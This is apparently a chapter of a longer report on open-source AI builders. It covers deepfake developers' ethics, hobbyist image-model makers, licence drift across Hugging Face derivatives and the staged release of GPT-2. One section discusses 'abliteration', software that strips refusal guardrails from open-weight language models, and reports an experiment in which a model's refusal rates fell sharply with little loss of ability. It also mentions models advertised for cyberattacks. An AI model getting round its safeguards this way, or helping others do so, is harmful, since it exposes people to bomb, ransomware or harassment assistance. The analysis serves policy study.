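For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in the deepfake project. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. Some wrote or tested the code, some helped users or moderated the forums, and others used the software as a hobby or for paid work. No company backed the project, though it accepted donations. More than 500 users were often online at once.

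The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most. They had good reason to, since a 2019 study the researchers cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it showing female celebrities.

The project's leaders opposed that use but believed they could do little to prevent it. They cited freedom zero, which the project's GPL licence guarantees. One contributor said of the licence, "There is no takesies-backsies." A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer free help and ideas. But the current leaders had chosen the GPL themselves when they rewrote the original code, which an anonymous Reddit user had posted. Widder and colleagues noticed that one leader who regretted his lack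 of control did not mention that he had helped choose the licence.

The leaders had also discussed adding a filter against pornography, or a watermark to show that a video was fake. Many participants saw no point, since anyone can remove such features from open-source code. Some also disliked the idea of forcing restrictions on people's own computers. One leader worried that users would all move to an unfiltered copy run by people without ethical guidelines or moderators. However, another participant thought a filter would stop many people, because those who wanted pornography were rarely interested in how the software worked, and only very good programmers could remove the filter.

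Many participants also thought deepfakes would keep improving no matter what they themselves did. One leader said his project had probably contributed to an attempt to influence an election, but that whoever was responsible would otherwise have found another app. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and said only the user was to blame for a harmful video.

Members also believed that openness did some good. They were proud of giving ordinary people a technology that had belonged to academics and film studios, and they pointed out that open code is easier to check. Someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source deepfake app, where it was harder to spot because outsiders could not read the code.

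Some participants argued that more deepfakes would make the public safer by teaching people to distrust what they see, which one leader called "inoculation". This distrust might help against fake news, though it could also lead people to dismiss genuine videos. It does little for a woman whose face appears in pornography, because the video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Other participants were reassured that convincing deepfakes were still hard to make, but the project's leaders were working to make them more realistic.

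### The limits its members set

The leaders still published a statement that the software was not for changing faces without consent or for hiding that a video was fake. They refused to help people make pornography and could immediately ban anyone who even discussed sexual content in the chat rooms.

Refusing help was compatible with freedom zero, because the licence gives users the code but no right to a volunteer's time. It was an obstacle for some users, because setting up the program took a fair amount of manual work. But it only worked on people who admitted what they were doing. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix bugs, though he accepted that he could arguably ban those users.

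Members disagreed about what was morally acceptable. Many cared most about consent, while one judged a video by whether he would show it to his mother. Another thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent as long as nobody else saw it. A leader who had no objection to pornography supported the complete ban because he could not tell whether the people in a video had consented or were adults.

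They also wanted to protect the project. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before removing the login page. A leader who was asked how he would feel about a use he disagreed with said he would not feel particularly bad, but it would bother him if the video went viral with the project's name attached.

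The leaders' convictions are therefore hard to separate from their response to outside pressure. Nobody measured whether the rules reduced how much pornography people made with the software. Widder and colleagues write that the efforts had clear effects, but their evidence is that users thought the developers were doing all they could.

### Nineteen people who make image models

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. Seventeen were hobbyists with other full-time jobs, including a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers. The other two were freelancers who took commissions. Fifteen were men, three were women, and one preferred not to say. All 19 made derivative models, for subjects such as anime characters, 1980s fashion and Afro hairstyles. The study is therefore the best available evidence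 on hobbyist builders, though it does not cover people who make language models.

The researchers showed each participant safety rules based on Civitai's, which ban models that depict real people or sexualise minors, among others. Twelve participants said platforms should firmly prohibit models capable of serious harm. Seven objected to strict policies.

The seven did not defend harmful models. They mainly worried that they could not promise their own models were safe, because they had not made the base model and could not control what users typed into the finished one. A freelancer who makes realistic portraits said he was responsible for avoiding harmful training data and writing clear documentation, and that users were responsible for how they used the model.

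Some creators also feared that broad rules would restrict harmless work. One designer, who makes models for memes about football players, supported restrictions to protect minors and prevent hate speech but thought that a ban on depicting real people left too little room for humour. Support for firm bans in general may therefore be a poor predictor of how a builder will react to a rule that affects his own models.

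Two of the three women wanted platforms to go further and make creators responsible for models that misrepresent social groups. They pointed out that the anime pictures people commonly train models on exaggerate women's breasts and hips.

A few participants took precautions without being asked. One had come across harmful models while combining other people's work, so she began testing models before using them. Another tested several base models with a fixed set of prompts and chose the safer ones. But the football-meme designer said people tend to treat this kind of work as time-consuming and optional. An engineer who makes superhero characters said that "ethics are boring" and that creators make offensive models because audiences want them.

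In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues saw signs of social desirability bias, which is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. They began later interviews by describing common public worries about open models, then asked whether any had come up in the participant's own work. This may have made it easier to admit to problems, but it also revealed what the researchers were worried about. The support for firm bans is probably the least reliable finding, because expressing it is respectable and requires no sacrifice. Unflattering admissions, such as the deepfake leader's remark about crash reports, deserve more weight.

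### What creators' communities punish

Seventeen of the 19 participants relied heavily on other creators for advice, and most of these used Discord. Community members tested one another's models, found errors and suggested training images. The communities also had rules, mostly about giving credit and not copying. A community might expel someone who replicated another member's model, and one participant described being flagged as a step "nobody is ready to take" if they were serious about their work.

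Community members did not strictly enforce hosting platforms' bans on models that could produce explicit harmful images unless a member was hurt. This fits the pattern among software developers, who enforce duties to one another more readily than duties to outsiders. But the evidence is slim, because only four participants said they put their community's rules ahead of the platform's, and the researchers cite just one of them as evidence of the lack of enforcement.

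The creators may not have been indifferent to victims. They can easily recognise copies of their own models, but misuse usually happens on the user's own computer, where the creator can't see it. Copying also threatens what many of these creators wanted from the hobby. Nine worried that other people would take attention away from their work, and several hoped to earn money from it eventually.

Their concern for credit did not always extend to the artists whose pictures they used. Participants often collected artwork from the internet without checking whether its licence allowed this. One engineer did not consider it stealing, because the finished models very rarely reproduced an original picture. Another participant said it was hard to find affordable licensed pictures that suited his ideas.

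Six participants shared models only in private channels with people they trusted. This limits how many people can misuse a model, but the participants mostly did it to avoid being copied or blamed. They also felt less need to write disclaimers for people they knew, so if someone passed the model on, it might reach strangers without warnings.

### Credit as protection and advertising

Kang and colleagues also asked participants about two attribution tools, which were meant to inform users and viewers by recording where a model or image came from. The first was a form where creators could list the base model, the training data, any safety checks and the people who had influenced them. The second was a small mark on AI-generated images that viewers could click to see which model had produced them.

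The creators were more interested in what the tools could do for them. Eight saw the form as a way to keep control of a model after release. The portrait maker said it would set clear limits on use and protect his reputation, since he could show that he had forbidden any abusive images people made. Some also wanted to block users who made unethical images. One had seen people make pornography with his model even though he disapproved.

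Participants also saw attribution as advertising, and some liked the idea of a mark that worked as a logo and led viewers to their other models. A few already asked for something similar, such as a watermark or a mention by name. Others feared that a visible mark would annoy users, or that the record would reveal private details such as the small communities they belonged to. Three suggested letting users decide whether the mark appeared, but anyone who wanted to deceive people would turn it off.

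Kang and colleagues warn that creators might omit or distort details about their training data while making sure their own name is prominent. Participants were mostly reacting to demonstrations, so their answers show what they hoped to get from the tools, not how they would fill them in. A platform could still make use of their wish for credit, for example by promoting a creator's name only on models with a full description of the training data, though it would need some way to catch invented descriptions.

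### Why some people publish models without guardrails

None of the 30 interviewees set out to argue for removing a language model's guardrails. The best-known person who argues for this is Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes them automatically. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, he compared AI to a search engine and said that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objected to "this very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate. He also feared that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever.

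*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports that Weidmann, an ideological builder, calls guardrails "censorship". But he is unusually outspoken, and thousands of other abliterated models come from people who have not given interviews. Some of them may be closer to the novelist who wants to write crime scenes, or to the r/LocalLLaMA members who wanted horror stories and erotic role-play. These users make a less political case for autonomy, which is that the model runs on their own computer and its guardrails sometimes block harmless requests.

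Researchers also have practical reasons for wanting these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, of a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Both men also warned about the dangers, which makes their account of the benefits more credible.

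These uses do not require a public download, since a developer could give approved researchers a version without guardrails. A hobbyist could reply that companies would then decide who counts as a researcher and would probably turn away people without a university or an employer.

Andrew Arditi and his colleagues published research in 2024 on how models refuse requests, which helped lay the groundwork for abliteration. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about the result. Such research can help developers see how fragile their guardrails are, but it can also help other people remove them.

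### Would someone else have released it anyway?

The inevitability argument depends on whether one more release would make misuse cheaper, reduce the skill it requires or bring it within reach of more people. If it would do none of these, the builder is right that holding back would achieve little.

Software that automates the removal of guardrails reduced the skill required. Schwartz said the job once took a senior specialist at a leading AI company, and now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. Someone else might have written similar software, but perhaps later or in a form that was harder to use. Now that it exists, another copy of an old model with its guardrails removed makes much less difference than the software did.

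Ready-made copies still make models without safeguards available to more people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering such models to everyone. Ready-made copies also seem to perform nearly as well as the originals. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the original scored about 90%. The altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, but its abilities did not fall significantly.

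Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But Tech Against Terrorism, a non-commercial group, reached a similar conclusion. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a commentary in the journal CTC Sentinel, reports that Hadley's team at the group found almost no guardrails left on the abliterated models it tested.

The effect of restraint also depends on how many people show it. Suppose that 20 builders are each able to publish a dangerous model and decide independently. One of them wonders whether it is worth holding back. This table shows the chance that at least one of the other 19 will publish:

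| Chance that each of the others publishes | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 1% | 17% |

If half of builders are willing to publish, one person's restraint will almost certainly not keep the model off the internet. But they may be willing partly because each expects the others to publish, in which case the belief that release is inevitable makes it more likely. A norm against publishing could change that, but it would have to be very strong, because even if only one builder in twenty would publish, the model is more likely than not to appear.

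Such a norm could still delay a release. On an Open Source Initiative podcast, David Gray Widder, who led the deepfake study, accepted that deepfakes would improve without any particular volunteer, but said many open-source projects are short of help, so withdrawing it can slow them down. He also called a removable filter a "speed bump" and argued that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women it protected.

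The builders' best reply is that whoever replaces them may be worse. The deepfake project's leaders said that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website for technical support. If the moderated project had closed, some of its users would probably have moved to the rival. This is a good reason to keep running a project that enforces rules, but it doesn't justify publishing an unguarded model and ignoring how people use it.

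### Is a model just a tool?

The comparison with paint works best for models with many uses. Paint can cover almost anything, and the railway-poster adapter is poorly suited to hurting someone. A face-swapping program is narrower, and an adapter trained to show one real woman naked has hardly any other use. On the podcast, Widder gave the example of a gun, which a person could throw like a Frisbee but which is poorly suited to it. Design makes some uses easier than others, and the designer is at least partly responsible for that.

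By this test, a general language model without guardrails is closer to paint than the adapter is, because it can still write code, translate letters and help with a crime novel. But some builders advertise a much narrower purpose. Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face that their makers promoted for cyberattacks. The makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests.

These builders could reply that companies hire security professionals to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, and that this work requires a model that will not refuse these tasks. They could add that the label is only marketing and that the file may be much like any other altered model. Both points are fair, but the label still shows which users the builders hoped to attract, so they cannot easily claim they had no purpose in mind.

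Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing guardrails merely turns a model into "an answering machine", but Hunter's experience suggests otherwise. He described altered models that cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no one else to talk to. Search engines do not usually praise such ideas. The cheerful manner probably comes from the company's original training, so the person who removed the guardrails is not responsible for it, but removing them lets the model respond that way to a user who wants to build a bomb.

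Nobody knows how much use of these models is harmful, because the models run on private computers. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Such stories show that some people try to misuse these models, but not what share of users do, and builders have no better evidence that almost all use is innocent.

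### Who should decide what a model refuses?

Some supporters of open models argue that openness itself makes models safer. Wright reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in an open letter in July 2026 that open weights are well suited to effective safeguards because a broad community can examine them. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms from how people build a system and harms from how people use it. Openness helps with the first kind, such as biased training data or a hidden cryptocurrency miner, because outsiders can find the fault and fix it. It helps much less when the software works as intended and someone uses it to hurt another person.

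Because GLM 5.3's weights were public, Anthropic could alter the model and report how weak its guardrails were. But Z.ai cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can update it, as Hadley points out.

Weidmann's objection to companies deciding what everyone may ask is harder to answer. Some Chinese models, for instance, refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and it is difficult to argue that removing that refusal makes a model less safe. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open-weight models allow activists to fight authoritarianism. Stefano Maffulli, the podcast's host, recalled that the United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon, though people now rely on it to protect their phones, and terrorists use it too.

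However, the case for open weights does not necessarily justify removing every guardrail. Encryption mainly protects its user, while a model's output can affect other people. A student whose classmate puts her face into a sexual picture has no more say when each user decides what a model may do than when a company decides.

Builders who distrust companies can also write their own rules. They could publish a model that discusses politics, medicine and violent fiction freely but still refuses to help someone build a bomb. The deepfake project's leaders did something similar when they decided for themselves whom they would help. No one seems to have counted how many builders replace a company's guardrails with their own instead of just removing them. If very few do, despite having the skill, distrust of companies is probably only part of their motive.

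## Do model builders keep the use restrictions in AI licences?

Many base models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, and anyone who publishes a modified version has to decide whether to keep those terms. Hugging Face shows a licence label on a model's page, and researchers have used these labels to compare the licences of hundreds of thousands of models with those of the derivatives and apps built from them. The labels cover everyone on the platform, including companies and universities, and none of these studies separates out hobbyists.

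### How a RAIL works

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets anyone use, change and share a model, as long as they avoid a list of banned uses and apply the same list to whoever receives the model or a derivative from them. The language model BLOOM has such a licence, which bans uses including breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

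The duty to pass the list on resembles copyleft, except that it preserves limits on use instead of access to source code.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. One of the seven was Llama 2's licence, which works similarly to a RAIL but isn't called one. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, while fewer mentioned medicine or weapons.

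Some RAILs also limit a model to research. An OpenRAIL has no such limit, so a hobbyist can sell an OpenRAIL model or merge it with others as long as she passes on the use restrictions. If she merges models with different RAILs, she will probably have to follow the stricter restrictions.

### Chosen or inherited?

Researchers first proposed licences like these in 2018, and BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, provided a prominent example in 2022. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had released well-known language, code, vision or robotics projects under similar terms. The four wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. Ordinary open-source licences could not address that worry, so the alternative to a use-restricted licence was often to publish without restrictions or not at all.

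Even these experts found licences difficult. One, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, said adapting a licence was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Another avoided altering an existing licence because people would struggle to tell the versions apart. All four had worked in AI for at least eight years, so they are a poor guide to what hobbyists think.

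RAILs then spread quickly. In September 2022, 209 repositories on Hugging Face had one, or 1% of those with any licence. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) by January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) by January 2024.

Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose RAIL dates from August 2022. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL, and McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives. A hobbyist who trained Stable Diffusion to draw railway posters had to keep its terms even if she disagreed with them, and her model would still count towards the 41,700. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many people wanted use restrictions.

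Nobody has counted how many builders chose a RAIL and how many inherited one, but use of a free online tool for writing RAILs gives a rough idea. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, report that people used it to make 308 licences in its first 14 months. The number of deliberate choices is higher, because anyone can pick a standard RAIL without the tool. The research-only version was the most popular, and the paper's examples include self-driving cars, earth observation and medical analysis, so many of the users were probably academics.

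By 2025 RAILs' share of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence had halved to 12.1%, although their number had almost doubled to about 79,000. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a higher share for AI-specific licences, 19.0% in April of that year, probably because they sorted licences differently. Use restrictions are still fairly common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models and found that 17.8% had a custom licence with a use policy. Another 3.4% belonged to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate use policy.

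### How the terms get lost

Suppose a company releases an image model under a RAIL that forbids harassment. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to imitate portrait photographs from the 1920s, and a developer then uses the fine-tuned version in a phone app.

| Person | What they do | Duty that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Publishes the base model with the full RAIL | None |
| Hobbyist | Uploads his derivative and selects "MIT" as its licence | Passing on the use restrictions |
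| App developer | Sees only "MIT", and includes the MIT text and the hobbyist's name in her app | Passing on the use restrictions, though she doesn't know they exist |
| Most users | Turn holiday photos into old portraits | None |
| One user | Makes degrading portraits of a colleague | Obeying the ban on harassment |

The hobbyist has broken the licence, but neither he nor most of the app's users have misused the model. An audit of licence labels would record two failures before anyone had done any harm, and it would miss the harassment, which happens on a private phone.

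The app developer did everything the label asked. To find the restrictions, she would have had to look up the model the hobbyist started from and read its licence. The company's terms may still apply legally, since the hobbyist could not give away rights he didn't have, but the developer never saw the ban on harassment that she needed to know about.

Licence drift is a change of licence terms along a chain of derived models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats it as a conflict when a derivative of a RAIL model omits the use restrictions. It also warns that putting an ordinary licence on a derivative of a model with AI-specific terms, such as Llama or Gemma, creates severe legal uncertainty.

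### From base model to derivative

Hobbyists mostly build derivatives of base models. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 parent-derivative pairs of Hugging Face models and found that the labels differed in 14.98% of them. Most builders therefore kept the parent's label. But many parent models had permissive licences without use restrictions, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often people kept the terms of a restricted model.

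When builders did change the label, they tended to move in the same direction. Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and they forbid sexually explicit content. Builders who changed a Gemma label most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither rule. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted all the changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Stable Diffusion's RAIL and most versions of the Llama licence came early in the order, while permissive and copyleft licences mostly came later.

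Some builders, however, apparently add use restrictions that the parent model lacked, since the plain "openrail" label came sixteenth, after both MIT and Apache. The labels are also self-reported and can mislead. A builder may select "Apache 2.0" but include Google's terms in a separate file, or keep the Gemma label without ever having read those terms.

### From model to app

The best-known figures on licence drift come from the next step, where developers build models into software. These developers often did not make the models themselves.

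Jewitt and colleagues collected licence information on 1.6 million models in 2025, but they traced only those with more than 20 likes into apps. They searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded one of these models and found about 136,000 projects. They compared the licences in 362,424 pairs of a model and a project where both licences were known. In 128,568 pairs (35.5%), the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of the conflicts, a permissive licence had replaced an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that type.

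The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The researchers got 3.2% when they used the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover AI-specific licences. Their own rules require an app to include the model's terms even if the developer's code has a different licence. But many apps contain no copy of the model and only download it from Hugging Face when they run. The developer may intend her MIT licence to cover only the code she wrote, and a court might find that she had not distributed the model. The audit is therefore better evidence that app users don't see the restrictions than that a third of developers broke the law.

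A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an app. AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to app. StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 apps built on it with a known licence had dropped that licence. The chains include only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and these makers may be more or less careful than most.

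### Even permissive terms get lost

MIT and Apache 2.0 also have conditions, though mild ones. Anyone who shares the work has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

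The researchers then looked at apps that used one of the few models with both. The app kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of the 2,104 links between such a model and an app (5.75%).

This audit is a useful comparison, even though it does not test use restrictions, because hardly anyone objects to including a copyright notice. If people leave out terms that are easy to include and offend nobody, a missing list of banned uses is weak evidence that they opposed it.

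It also comes closest to comparing different kinds of publisher. The 15 most followed verified organisations in the data, including Google, Microsoft and Intel, provided both the licence text and a copyright notice for only 7 of 462 models and datasets (1.5%). Companies with legal departments did no better than everyone else, so hobbyists are probably not unusually careless.

### Why people drop the restrictions

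Builders might drop a list of banned uses because they don't know about it, because the upload page makes it easy to leave out by accident, because a familiar licence is less trouble, or because they object to the restrictions. None of the audits involved asking builders for their reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

**Ignorance** probably explains much of the non-compliance. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers treat models like ordinary software packages, most of which have permissive licences. The experts in McDuff and colleagues' interviews struggled with licences too, and a hobbyist is less likely to have a lawyer to ask. Standard licence-checking tools don't help, because they cannot trace a chain from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an app on GitHub.

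**Default settings** also seem to matter. Developers on GitHub usually put the licence in a separate file, which people copy along with the code. Builders on Hugging Face usually state it in the model card, where 97% of the models and datasets in the permissive-washing audit had their licence information. On GitHub, 74.2% of the permissively licensed apps had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. The two sites have different users, so their design may not explain the whole gap.

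Copyleft licences give some support to both explanations. In the 2026 audit of chains, they were kept in 39.0% of steps from model to app, compared with 4.2% for AI-specific licences. Software developers have known about copyleft for decades and have tools that detect it. But some of the matches are probably coincidences, because a developer may choose the GPL for her own code without looking at the model's licence.

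**Convenience** is hard to distinguish from ignorance. In the 2025 audit, the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and apps. Most developers could therefore have complied by choosing a different licence, which isn't possible when the terms contradict each other, as they do when a RAIL model is combined with GPL code. However, MIT is familiar and quick to select.

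**Defiance** is the least studied explanation, though it would matter most for ideological builders. Someone who publishes a version of Gemma for erotic role-play has an obvious reason to drop a ban on sexual content. A builder who believes that users should be free to run a model for any purpose may replace a RAIL with the MIT licence on principle. Researchers could test this by taking one restricted base model and checking whether makers who advertise removing its guardrails drop its licence restrictions more often than other makers do, but none of these audits did.

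Defiance is unlikely to be the main reason overall that builders drop the use restrictions, since people who opposed only those restrictions would have no reason to drop copyright notices as well. But licence labels are a poor way to detect defiance, because a builder who thinks the restrictions are illegitimate can copy the RAIL in full and ignore it. He would then look more compliant than a hobbyist who picked MIT out of habit.

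### Could a developer enforce the restrictions?

A builder who drops the restrictions seems to face little legal risk. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many such terms are probably unenforceable in the United States.

A software licence normally relies on copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. But US copyright protects work by human authors, and an automated training process, rather than a person, sets the billions of numbers (parameters) in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the parameters are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

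A company could reply that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of unreadable numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the code that the computer turned into those numbers, whereas nobody wrote the model's parameters in that way. The company might instead claim that the model is a compilation of its training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and telling a court that the model contained copies of other people's work would help the authors who are suing AI companies.

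Without copyright, the company would have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the contract. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to accept the terms first. The app developer in the example never dealt with the company and saw only an MIT label. People also regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or left out, so even a direct user of the base model may not have agreed to the company's terms.

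Federal law may also defeat some contract claims. If copyright law leaves everyone free to copy something, a company may not be able to forbid copying by contract, and US appeals courts disagree about when this applies. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance in court than bans on building competing models, but they expect most of them to be hard to enforce.

Their argument also affects permissive licences. If nobody owns a model's parameters, the hobbyist who labelled his model MIT gave people permission they didn't need. The permissive-washing audit is more cautious about the risk and notes that courts have enforced open-source conditions, but those cases concerned code that people had written.

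In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers had plenty of opportunities, since people have used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the model's licences almost always prohibit. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues wrote that responsible-use clauses were still untested in court.

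Among developers, Meta came closest to enforcement in 2023, when it used copyright notices to try to have unofficial copies of Llama taken down. It gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners over sexual images made with altered open models, but the suit was based on California business law rather than a model licence.

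Enforcement would be difficult even if the law were clear, because misuse is harder to detect than a GPL violation. A scan can show that an app uses a RAIL model, but not what people do with the app. McDuff and colleagues found almost no tools for tracking whether users obey the restrictions, and they expect small teams and academics to struggle most. A hobbyist who released a model under a RAIL would be even less likely to catch misuse.

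### Developers that gave up their restrictions

Some developers have dropped use restrictions from their own licences. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model with use restrictions but put its R1 model under an MIT licence. Ai2, an American research institute, first published its Dolma training dataset under a licence it had written to limit risky uses. It later switched Dolma to a licence without such limits, which allowed it to release OLMo, a language model trained on the data, under Apache 2.0.

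According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL. They think developers care about misuse but are unsure about clauses that lack standard wording and haven't been tested in court. As a compromise, Microsoft releases its Phi models under an open-source licence and, in separate guidance, asks users to obey the law and take care with high-risk uses.

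These decisions may affect hobbyists more than any audit of their compliance, because hobbyists can only keep or drop restrictions that came with the base model. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, which developers often adapt, among the model families without use restrictions, so people who publish Qwen derivatives have none to pass on.

A hobbyist who wants to limit how people use her Qwen derivative would have to add the limits herself, and a sentence about harassment below an Apache label wouldn't reliably do this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and sets out all the conditions for sharing the work, leaving no room for limits on use. She would need to release her version under a RAIL, and anyone who disliked its terms could use the original model instead.

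### What a licence can still do

A restriction may be useful even if no court would enforce it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that RAILs can express ethical commitments and set expectations for responsible use, but cannot control harm without wider oversight. A hobbyist who makes realistic portraits can point to the licence when someone asks for help with an abusive image. A forum moderator can cite it when banning a user, and a hosting platform can treat a breach as grounds for removing a model.

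The licences also show some agreement about what is unacceptable. BLOOM, Llama and Gemma come from very different organisations, but all three have terms against harassment. Builders who see similar restrictions on model after model may come to regard them as normal, which would be a change in norms rather than in law. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

The law can also give licences some backing. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep them. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the markers must revoke the licence within 96 hours, though this doesn't delete the copy on a hobbyist's computer.

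The main danger is that governments and developers will expect too much from these terms. When a US government agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta cited Llama 2's list of prohibited uses as one of its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers not to take such assurances at face value, and would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A law would apply to someone who used a model to harass a colleague, whether or not that person had seen the licence. It could also protect legitimate research, which broad terms of use can discourage.

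A licence can influence only people who see it, so the easiest improvement would be to keep its text attached to derivative models. Hugging Face could fill in the parent model's licence automatically when someone uploads a derivative, and ask for a reason if the builder changes it. This would reach people who pick MIT out of habit, as compulsory two-factor login reached developers who had never thought about it. It would miss many derivatives, because only 29.6% of the models in the permissive-washing researchers' data name the model they came from. The user who wanted degrading portraits of a colleague could also still make them, even after seeing that the licence forbids them.

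## Do volunteer builders delay, document and test their releases?

Licences are meant to limit what people do with a model after its release. Before release, builders can also delay publication, document the model's risks or test how it responds to harmful requests. The evidence on delays comes from a few well-known cases involving students and volunteers, while most of the evidence on documentation covers everyone who publishes on Hugging Face.

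### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "staged release" and says the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks and everyone else time to prepare.

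OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper and published some of its code, so anyone with enough computing power could try to make a copy. The plan therefore depended on people OpenAI did not employ. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traced what happened to similar models that others made that year:

| Who made it | Date in 2019 | Parameters | What they did with the model |
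|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | Similar to the largest GPT-2 | Gave it to researchers who asked, then published it in September |
| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate | June | 1.5 billion | Kept it private |
| Facebook and Harvard | June | 1.4 billion | Kept it private |
| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students | August | 1.5 billion | Published it |
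| Nvidia | August | 8.3 billion | Published the training code but not the model |
| Salesforce | September | 1.6 billion | Published it |

Hugging Face also trained a version and said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to hold back because they review papers before publication and employ policy and public relations staff who worry about risky releases. Nobody reviewed the two student projects in this way, so the students had to decide for themselves.

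### One student changes his mind

Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free computing power that he valued at about $43,000. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

He acted partly because he distrusted authority and thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that "it was much cooler to do something scary", so OpenAI's warning made the model more attractive to copy, at least for him.

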